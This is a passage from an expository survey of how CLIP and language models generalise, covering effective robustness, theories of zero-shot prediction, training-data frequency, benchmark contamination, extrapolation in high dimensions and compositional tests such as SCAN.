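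CLIP was also tested on seven sets of photographs and drawings that differ from ImageNet in natural ways. The gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on these sets was up to 75% smaller than for ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

Training a new final layer for CLIP on ImageNet's labelled photographs removed most of this advantage. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet, and it also rose on ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set. But it fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions of objects and by 3.8 points on ObjectNet. Although the average over the seven shifted sets fell only slightly, CLIP lost almost all its effective robustness, because a classifier with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet would normally do better on those sets than one with 76.2%.

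*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning CLIP models from several sources on ImageNet reduced their effective robustness, but it remained significant for almost all of the pretraining datasets. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Shi and others that casts doubt on the measure. Effective robustness normally treats ImageNet as the in-distribution data, although CLIP was not trained on it. When Shi and others used a set of Flickr photographs as a second reference, no model was significantly more robust than the rest.

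Later models of the same type are more accurate and can be cheap to train. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) cites one, CLIPA-v2, that reached 81.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet with a training budget of $10,000, and 81.8% with another $4,000. As the paper's title indicates, a larger text encoder does not always help.

### Where the robustness comes from

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: training set size, the training distribution, learning from language, prompts, and the contrastive loss.

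Earlier work had already ruled out size, since more images from the same distribution do not raise effective robustness.

To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one set of models on the photographs and this text using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the two sets were about equally accurate under distribution shift, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. The models that learned from the Flickr text alone reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the result is less certain for stronger models.

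The second experiment used about 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robust models. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the photographs without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar, even though it had no language model.

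Over a hundred variations in the prompts, including random words around the class name, produced no real gain in effective robustness. Other contrastive methods applied to ImageNet photographs also produced no real gain. That left the training distribution as the main cause of the robustness. Language still helps indirectly, because captions let people assemble a varied training set without labelling every picture.

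Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to its more diverse training data, but their experiments compared only a few datasets and did not vary diversity separately. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources of images and text, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best for every distribution shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, while all six gave about the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

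Nguyen and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 7.5 million image-text pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection taken from web pages. The models' robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from each source alone. The same was true when they used all 30 million pairs. A mixture is presumably more diverse than either source, so diversity alone cannot explain robustness. Which images the data contain, and how they relate to the test images, seems to matter more.

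### Captions as a link between pictures and labels

Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, ask how much a classifier loses by learning from captions instead of labels. Let $X$ be a picture, $Y$ its label and $Z$ a caption. Their theory involves three distributions:

- **The pretraining distribution $P$** pairs pictures with captions.
- **The test distribution $Q$** pairs pictures with labels.
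- **The prompt distribution $\rho$** pairs labels with captions. The user determines it by choosing the prompts.

For telling cats from dogs, let $r(Y)$ be 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. The direct predictor is

$$\eta_*(x) = \mathbb{E}_Q[r(Y) \mid X = x],$$

the true probability that picture $x$ shows a dog. No classifier that uses only the picture can have a lower expected squared error, but learning it directly requires labelled pictures. The indirect predictor uses captions instead, in two steps:

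$$g_\rho(z) = \mathbb{E}_\rho[r(Y) \mid Z = z], \qquad \eta_\rho(x) = \mathbb{E}_P[g_\rho(Z) \mid X = x].$$

The first step gives the probability that caption $z$ describes a dog, according to the prompts. The second averages this probability over the captions that picture $x$ might have in the pretraining data.

Suppose a photograph clearly shows a dog. In the pretraining data, 70% of such photographs are captioned "my puppy" and 30% "a quiet afternoon". Every picture captioned "my puppy" shows a dog, but only half of those captioned "a quiet afternoon" do, and the rest show cats. If the prompts reflect these proportions, the indirect predictor gives "dog" a probability of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$, while the direct predictor gives it a probability of 1.

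The two predictors coincide if the prompts and the pretraining data correctly describe the test pictures, and if picture and label are independent given the caption. Independence here means that someone who knows the caption would learn nothing more about the label from the picture. To prove the result, imagine that every test picture has a caption that nobody has seen. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[r(Y) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[r(Y) \mid X, Z] \,\big|\, X\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[r(Y) \mid Z] \,\big|\, X\big].$$

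The first equality always holds, since averaging over captions in two stages gives the same result as averaging once. The second uses independence to drop $X$ from the inner average. In the example, independence holds for "my puppy" but fails for "a quiet afternoon", because the photograph shows which animal it is and the caption does not.

### Three sources of error

Let $\hat\eta$ be the predictor that someone actually obtains from $N$ pretraining pairs and $M$ prompts. Up to constant factors, its mean squared difference from the direct predictor is at most

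$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y \mid Z)]}_{\text{residual dependence}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(g_\rho(Z) - g_Q(Z))^2\big]}_{\text{prompt bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\eta(X) - \eta_\rho(X))^2\big]}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Residual dependence, $I$, measures how much a picture and its label still depend on each other once the caption is known. For a given caption, let $S$ be how often a picture and a label occur together, divided by how often they would if they were independent. Then $I$ is the average of $(S-1)^2$ over pictures and labels drawn independently for that caption. For "my puppy", the label is always "dog", so $S = 1$ and $I = 0$. For "a quiet afternoon", correct combinations occur twice as often as they would under independence and wrong ones never occur, so $S$ is either 2 or 0 and $I = 1$. Better prompts and more data of the same kind do not reduce $I$.

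Prompt bias measures how far $g_\rho$ is from $g_Q$, the true share of dogs among test pictures with each caption. It would be large if a user meant the bird by "crane" but wrote prompts that described building sites.

Estimation error comes from having only finite numbers of pairs ($N$) and prompts ($M$). Mehta and Harchaoui bound it for two approaches. CLIP resembles the one that estimates how much more often a picture and a caption occur together than they would by chance. A weighted sum of products of their embeddings, much like CLIP's similarity score, can approximate this ratio. One term in the bound falls at a rate between $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/N$, and another falls as $1/M$. A further term measures how far the prompts differ from pretraining captions, and it does not shrink with more data. These rates come from kernel methods, an older type of statistical model, so they don't predict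 how fast CLIP learns.

Mehta and Harchaoui tested parts of the theory separately. In a simulation where they controlled residual dependence, the accuracy of a small CLIP model approached that of the direct predictor as the dependence went to zero.

One study of prompt bias used real captions of each class as prompts, drawn from the Flickr captions that Fang and colleagues had recovered. On tasks with 50 ImageNet classes, about 10 captions per class were enough to beat 18 standard prompt templates. Accuracy stopped improving at about 100 captions, and in one case the gain was almost 15 points. Sorting captions by class requires labels, so this is a test of the theory, not a practical zero-shot method.

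A language model then wrote the prompts. For photographs of textures, this raised top-five accuracy (the share of pictures whose true class was among the five ranked highest) by nearly 20 percentage points on two models. But for flowers, the single prompt "a photo of a ___, a type of flower" often did better than the generated ones. The experiments support the claim that prompts can cause much of the error, but the theory does not identify good prompts in advance.

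### Other theories

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP*, assume that a picture and its caption share one item from a fixed list of topics, and are otherwise independent. A picture and a caption match if they have the same topic. The theorem says that if CLIP's loss is close to the lowest achievable, the right class will usually be among the $r$ highest-scoring prompts. In their simplest case, the probability of missing it is at most

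$$\frac{(C+2)\left(\varepsilon + 2Be^{-\gamma/\tau}\right)}{\ln(1+r)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the excess loss, $B$ the batch size, $\tau$ one divided by the scale, and $C$ a positive number that depends on the number of topics and the batch size. The margin $\gamma$ is how far the scores of matching pairs can exceed those of other pairs.

With CLIP's batch size, a scale of 100 and a margin of 0.1, the term $2Be^{-\gamma/\tau}$ is about 3, and the bound on error for the top prompt is over 800%, which is vacuous. Raising the margin to 0.2 reduces the term to about 0.0001. Mehta and Harchaoui also object that the bound can grow with the batch size and does not explicitly depend on the quality of the prompts. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* proves newer bounds under which comparing against more wrong pairs can improve learning.

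Chen and colleagues also explain why the contrastive loss matters. An image encoder trained instead to predict the caption's embedding with the smallest squared error would predict an average caption, including details of wording unrelated to the picture. In one constructed case with $K$ classes, its zero-shot error is at least $1/(3K)$ however much data there is, although a classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings could still succeed.

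The paper's experiment is weaker evidence because it probably shows a different failure from the one in the theorem. Training only to bring matching embeddings together gave 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance, against 64% for CLIP's loss. A classifier trained with labels on the embeddings from the first method reached only 14%, so the encoder had lost nearly all the useful information, probably because the two encoders can satisfy this objective by giving every input the same embedding.

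Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI* that CLIP's training produces encoders that are approximately sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to a particular question, so CLIP's embeddings keep nearly all the information about which pictures and captions belong together. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) extends the result to other contrastive losses. However, Mehta and Harchaoui note that Oko and colleagues assume ideal prompts and test data, with no prompt bias or residual dependence.

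*A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (McDermott, Pollet and colleagues, October 2026) formally defines the ability itself. It treats the task $t$ as an input alongside the data $x$. A model is capable of any-task inference over a set of tasks if it can be used to turn every pair $(x, t)$ into a probability distribution over labels without further training. Even the cat-and-dog network qualifies if the set contains only that one task. The definition does not require good predictions, so a model that always gave the same answer would also qualify.

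McDermott and colleagues split a model's error into parts, one of which comes from the task description. Suppose a hospital wants to predict readmission within 7 days and, separately, within 30 days, but describes both tasks as "predict readmission". A patient who returns on day 20 has a different correct label in each task, so no model that receives only this description can always be right. The error from the description is a lower limit on the model's total error. The other parts can partly cancel out, and McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their full formula is mostly a matter of definition.

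### What the theories take as given

| Theory | What it explains | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Why a low contrastive loss gives accurate zero-shot classification | Pictures, captions and prompts share a fixed list of topics |
| Oko and colleagues | Why embeddings keep the information that a task needs | Ideal prompts and test data |
| Mehta and Harchaoui | How error depends on captions, prompts and the amount of data | Test pictures would have the same captions as in pretraining, and the two sets of pictures are similar enough |
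| McDermott and colleagues | What it means for a model to accept any task | A set of tasks, with no distribution shift |

The most important assumption is that the pretraining distribution matches the task. Mehta and Harchaoui first bound the estimation error on pretraining pictures. To extend the bound to test pictures, they need either a limit on how much likelier any picture is in testing than in pretraining, or an extra term for the difference between the two distributions. Chen and colleagues also allow some distribution shift, but only if a similar measure of distance is bounded. These conditions have the same weakness as the density-ratio bounds for ordinary classifiers. For MNIST digits, which were almost absent from CLIP's training data, the ratio would be enormous and the guarantee useless.

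Training on similar images is not enough if their captions leave out the information the task requires. For example, if most web captions for images of lymph tissue named the organ but did not mention whether a tumour was present, residual dependence would be high, and CLIP could detect tumours poorly even after training on millions of such images.

Fang and colleagues found experimentally that the training distribution is the main source of CLIP's robustness. The theories allow any pretraining distribution and cannot predict which tasks a particular collection of web data will support. Applying them to a real task would require measuring how often the pretraining data pair similar pictures with words that distinguish the classes.

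## How much of the success comes from what the training data already contain

A model pretrained on much of the web may do well on a task that seems new because its training data included something very similar. Experiments support this explanation for several well-known results. Models are more accurate on concepts and facts that were common in pretraining, and CLIP's accuracy on drawings falls by more than half when its training data contain only photographs. However, models can do well without having seen close copies of the test examples, and CLIP can also handle new combinations of familiar objects.

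### Concept frequency

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) first measured how often pictures of a thing appear with words for it in web data. They collected 4,029 concepts (class names, or nouns in captions and prompts) from 27 test sets, of which 17 were for classification, two for matching pictures with text and eight for generating pictures. They then counted each concept in five pretraining datasets of 3 million to about 400 million image-caption pairs.

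A concept's frequency was the number of image-caption pairs in which the caption mentioned it and the picture showed it. The captions were found by searching an index of their words, and the pictures by using an image-tagging model called RAM++. Checking both was important because captions often leave out what a picture shows. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the picture had none of the concepts in common.

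Udandarao and colleagues compared these counts with the zero-shot performance of 34 models, made up of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. Average performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency $f$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} f.$$

As an invented example, suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 10 percentage points. A concept with 100 examples then has an accuracy of 30%, one with 1,000 has 40%, one with 100,000 has 60%, and one with a million has 70%. Going from 30% to 40% takes 900 more examples, but going from 60% to 70% takes 900,000 more. "Exponential data" in the paper's title refers to this growth in the number of examples needed.

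Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data contain more near copies of the test images for those concepts. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the straight-line trend remained. They found the same trend in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images and captions, which had a very different mix of concepts.

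Over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the pretraining data. Udandarao and colleagues chose 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and built a test set of 130,000 images called "Let It Wag!". They tested 40 CLIP models, whose accuracy was up to 20 points lower on this set than on ImageNet. The gap was narrower for the best models. Among larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

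These results show that frequency predicts average performance well, but not that it is the only cause. The trend is across different concepts, so it does not directly show how adding pictures of one concept would change performance on it. Rare concepts may also be harder (a tropical kingbird, for example, resembles other kingbirds), and neither control accounts for this. Averaging concepts with similar frequencies also makes the trend look tidier than the underlying data.

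The training method also affects how closely a model's accuracy on a class follows that class's frequency in the training data. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that this correlation across ImageNet classes was weaker for CLIP than for ordinary supervised classifiers, and that it weakened further as the training data grew. This is partly because each CLIP training batch contains only some of the possible classes, so the model does not always have to distinguish a rare class from every common one. When Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on a random subset of classes at each step, its predictions also became less biased towards common classes.

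### New combinations of familiar objects

A model may need only separate examples of objects in its training data to recognise them together. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test photographs of objects that each appeared in a model's pretraining data, but never together. CLIP was nearly as good at finding the right photograph for a caption when the combination was new as when it was familiar. It was slightly worse at finding the right caption for a photograph.

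The frequencies of the separate objects predicted success on the new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues averaged these frequencies using the geometric mean, which for two objects is $\sqrt{f_1 f_2}$. If one object has a million examples and the other has 100, the mean is 10,000, the same as for two objects with 10,000 each. A single rare object can therefore lower success on a combination even when the other object is common.

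The combinations may be less new than they appear. An object counted as present only if both the caption and the image tagger identified it, so a training photograph could show two objects together and not be counted because its caption mentioned only one. The test also did not require CLIP to understand how the objects were related, such as which one was on top. Still, the result is good evidence that CLIP does not need a labelled example of every scene it recognises.

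### Removing similar images or a whole style

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training distribution, which may help because it contains images very similar to the test images. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, have near duplicates in the LAION-400M web collection, while only 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed this advantage by training a new CLIP model on LAION images that were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's training images were. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This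 removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images.

Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The new model scored 68.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and a classifier that was trained only on ImageNet and matched that score would be expected to classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. High similarity to individual test images therefore explains little of CLIP's effective robustness.

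In a later experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed a whole style of image instead. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train a classifier. They applied it with a strict threshold, at which about 98% of the validation images it accepted as natural really were. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP on different mixtures of the same total size:

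| 57 million training images | Average accuracy on natural images | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when renditions were excluded from the training data, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The classifier probably missed some renditions and left them in the training data, so the true loss may be larger.

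The two experiments removed different images, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. The first deleted only the sketches that closely resembled a test sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their style classifier to the 2023 training set from which they had removed images similar to any of six test sets. They found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 11 million, were renditions. In the 2023 paper, they had acknowledged that a model trained without the closest sketches of dogs could still learn from sketches of other animals.

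Together, the results suggest that CLIP needs plenty of training images in a similar style to a test sketch, though not close matches to the sketch itself. Most of the apparent generalisation to a new style depended on that style being in the training data. Some knowledge does carry over from photographs, since the 17.8% accuracy is well above chance for test sets with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

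### Facts and arithmetic in language models

Language models show similar effects. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model whose training text is public. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, with two worked examples in the prompt. It got 36% right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the tenth most common in the training text than when it was among the tenth least common. It was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23.

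A reliable method of multiplication would work equally well for common and rare numbers. But many common numbers are small or round, which may make them easier to multiply, so frequency need not account for the whole gap in accuracy. For addition, which the model did much better, the gap was only 17 points. *Pythia* (2023) later found that the link between frequency and accuracy in arithmetic and question answering emerged only in larger models. Frequency also cannot explain everything language models do, since newer ones have proved theorems that had no known proof.

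The evidence is stronger for factual questions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many pretraining documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as "Dante" and "Florence" for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, was right 25% of the time on questions with 10 such documents and over 55% of the time on questions with 10,000. The count was approximate, since only a third of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question.

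Kandpal and colleagues also considered whether questions about rare facts were simply harder. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they could read a relevant text before answering, so this measured their reading rather than their memory. A retraining experiment provides better evidence. The researchers chose questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all those documents from the training data and trained a new model with 4.8 billion weights. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had previously had many relevant documents. The deletion removed about 30% of the data, which also made the new model slightly worse in general, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

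Later work has confirmed the pattern and added the effect of model size. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted recall across languages, from early in training. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked the authors, title and other details against online catalogues. For 16 models from four families, they fitted the formula

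$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P + \beta\log_{10}S + \gamma),$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ came from the data.

Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the range, a tenfold increase in publications raised the score by about 0.08, while a tenfold increase in model size raised it by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four families. Making a model ten times larger would therefore make up for a topic having several hundred times fewer publications. $S$ is only a proxy for how often a topic appears in the training text, and it also reflects how many different papers there are to remember.

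### Near-equivalents of test questions

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Developers usually check for this by searching the training text for long strings of words or characters that match a test question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can still help a model reach the right answer.

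In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for semantic duplicates. These are training items that teach a model how to solve a test item even if the wording is quite different. The search covered all the data used after pretraining and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They first found the training items with embeddings most similar to those of the test items, then had another language model judge whether these were duplicates.

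They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. The standard filters they tried, even when combined, removed only 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates and 11% of the CodeForces ones. The MBPP result is not very surprising, because their definition of a duplicate includes any training item that poses a more general version of the same problem. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which many programmers have written code to do.

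Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on newly written duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, but it did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles. They call this shallow generalisation because the gains extend to new questions from the same benchmark but not to similar benchmarks. Training on texts that merely resembled the MuSR problems made little difference.

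The evidence for shallow generalisation is mixed. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles before and after the extra training, so that test might have missed a real improvement. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on another set of Python problems from 55% to 67%, which looks like ordinary learning. Training on semantic duplicates of logic puzzles did not help, and one kind of duplicate lowered accuracy.

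In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used a more realistic amount of contamination. They estimated from MBPP that a test item has about four semantic duplicates per 10,000 training examples, and added duplicates of half of MuSR at that rate. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half without added duplicates than the same models trained without any duplicates. The original Olmo 3 data had no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows what effect contamination can have, not how much it had inflated Olmo 3's MuSR score.

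### Why "interpolation" needs another definition

The usual geometric definition of interpolation does not support the claim, sometimes used to summarise all these findings, that networks only interpolate between their training examples. Under this definition, a network interpolates when it makes a prediction for a point inside the convex hull of its training examples, and extrapolates when the point is outside. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For numbers on a line, it is everything from the smallest to the largest.

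With many dimensions, almost every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, each with 12,288 values. If those values were independent, which is unrealistic, each value in a new picture would have a probability of 2/1,001 of falling outside the range of the 1,000 training values at the same position. The chance that every value falls within its range is about 1 in 50 billion, and even then the picture could lie outside the hull.

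Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. When $d$ is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds about

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

This is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions, and more than $10^{1845}$ for 12,288.

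Real images have much more structure than random points, but not enough to put most new images inside the hull of the training images. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, yet any new point on it lies outside the hull of the earlier ones, which is a polygon inside the circle. Balestriero and colleagues also tested the 512-dimensional internal representations of a network pretrained on ImageNet. When they used only 10 of these dimensions, at least 90% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for CIFAR and ImageNet. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise found that classifying images required extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional representation, although the extent of the extrapolation was "significant yet limited".

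These were ordinary in-distribution test images, which networks classify well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that even in-distribution generalisation requires extrapolation in this sense. The hull can also include clearly unfamiliar inputs. The average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph from the training set lies inside it, but looks like a double exposure, unlike anything in the training distribution. Whether an input lies inside the hull is therefore a poor predictor of how well a network will handle it.

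Distance from the nearest training examples is more informative. In the 2023 experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a near duplicate. It is also useful to measure how often a concept appears in the training data and whether a style appears there, but these measures can disagree. For a CLIP model trained only on photographs, a sketch of a dog shows a very common concept in an unfamiliar style. All three measures require a trained network to determine similarity, and that network has its own biases.

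### What "out-of-distribution" can mean for a model trained on the web

When a training set contains a little of almost everything, there may be no useful boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can learn more by choosing a property, such as a concept, a style or a type of problem, and asking how common it was in training.

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders can only estimate how often a concept appeared in it. Public data are a reasonable guide for common topics. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between concept frequencies in different image datasets, and Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between document counts in five text collections. CLIP models trained on private data also did badly on "Let It Wag!", a test set of concepts that are rare in public datasets, which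 suggests that these concepts were rare in the private data too. For models with public weights, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes a way to predict how often a term occurred in the pretraining data from the model's internal representations of facts.

None of these methods can show that something was absent from the training data. A few semantic duplicates among 10,000 examples were enough to raise scores, and a developer may have added synthetic data for a type of task that is rare on the public web. Questions written after a model was trained avoid exact copies, but they may still be nearly equivalent to older ones. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend testing each model on a second benchmark from the same field, since a gain on only one benchmark would suggest shallow generalisation.

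The most reliable way to test how much a model's success depends on particular training data is to remove those data from a known training set and train a new model, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with renditions. This is expensive, and only developers can retrain their much larger models, so other researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones. A strict claim that a leading model generalises out-of-distribution is therefore very hard to verify.

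Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers could try to bring every common task into the training distribution, and that shallow generalisation might then be good enough for most purposes. Users with uncommon tasks would still have a problem, because the frequency results predict the lowest accuracy on those tasks.

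## Language models on new tasks, combinations and lengths

Language models can perform tasks they weren't specifically trained on, because predicting varied text well requires working out what the writer is doing. They have often failed in controlled tests on new combinations of familiar parts and on problems longer than those in training. Better formats, written-out steps and access to tools have fixed many of these failures. In 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but they remain less reliable on work that no program can check.

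### Tasks contained in ordinary text

On the web, the text that follows a long article and the abbreviation "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") is most likely a summary. In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues therefore added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles to get GPT-2 to summarise them. Leaving it out lowered the model's score for overlap with reference summaries by 6.4 points, but even with it, the summaries scored barely better than three random sentences from the article.

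Instruction tuning makes zero-shot performance more reliable by fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. FLAN, the model from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although its fine-tuning left out the type of task being tested. The same year, Sanh and colleagues released T0, which had about a sixteenth as many weights as GPT-3 but matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets from unseen types of task. But instruction tuning made versions of FLAN with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity.

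Developers now instruction-tune nearly every chat model, so one stage of training can cover an input that another does not. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give the example of a coding request in an unusual format, which pretraining may have covered but instruction tuning did not. If the model fails, it may be able to write the code but not identify what the user wants.

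### Inferring the task from examples

Examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers without changing any of its weights, which is called in-context learning. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the model uses the examples to infer which task from pretraining the prompt belongs to. Let $t$ be a task, $D$ the examples and $x$ the new input. An ideal predictor gives the output $y$ a probability of

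$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D), \qquad p(t \mid D) \propto p(t)\, p(D \mid t).$$

Suppose that, before seeing any examples, the predictor assigns a probability of 1% to "translate into French" and 99% to "list related foods". If an example like "cheese => fromage" is 100 times as likely under translation, one such example raises translation's probability to about 50%, and two raise it to about 99%. A task that starts at zero probability stays at zero, however many examples the prompt contains.

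Min and colleagues found support for this account in 2022. When they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks hardly fell. The examples must have helped mainly by showing what kind of task it was, since the labels no longer taught the right answers.

Other results suggest that models can learn something new from a prompt. In 2023 Wei and colleagues reversed the labels on the examples in a prompt, so that positive reviews were marked "negative". Small models mostly kept giving the usual labels, but the largest ones gave the reversed labels. Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts containing examples of a linear function. Models that saw few different functions in pretraining behaved as if no others existed, but models that saw more than a certain number fitted new functions about as well as a standard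 statistical method.

That method is the ideal predictor if the task could be any linear function, so these results do not refute task inference. They imply that a model may be able to infer tasks well beyond those in its training data. This makes the account hard to test on a large language model, because nobody knows which tasks the model can infer.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Lake and Baroni's SCAN, published in 2018, tests whether a network can combine words it knows in new ways. The network turns commands such as "walk left and jump twice" into a sequence of actions. When the researchers split the commands at random into training and test sets, recurrent networks, the main kind of language network before transformers, got over 99% of the test commands right. In another test, the training set included "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appeared in all kinds of combinations.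 The networks got only about 1% of the combinations with "jump" right.

Later work showed that neural networks can pass this test. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues prompted an OpenAI model to split each command into shorter ones and solve them in order. With 14 examples, it reached at least 99% accuracy, even on commands longer than the examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model already knew English and could have seen SCAN, which had been public for four years, during training. Lake and Baroni provided better evidence in 2023 when they trained a small transformer on a stream of artificial tasks in which words kept changing meaning. It also got over 99% of the "jump" commands right but still failed on longer commands. The original failure therefore came largely from training that never required the network to recombine words.

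Multi-digit multiplication requires many steps. Dziri and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, and it did well on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of familiar calculations instead of following a general procedure.

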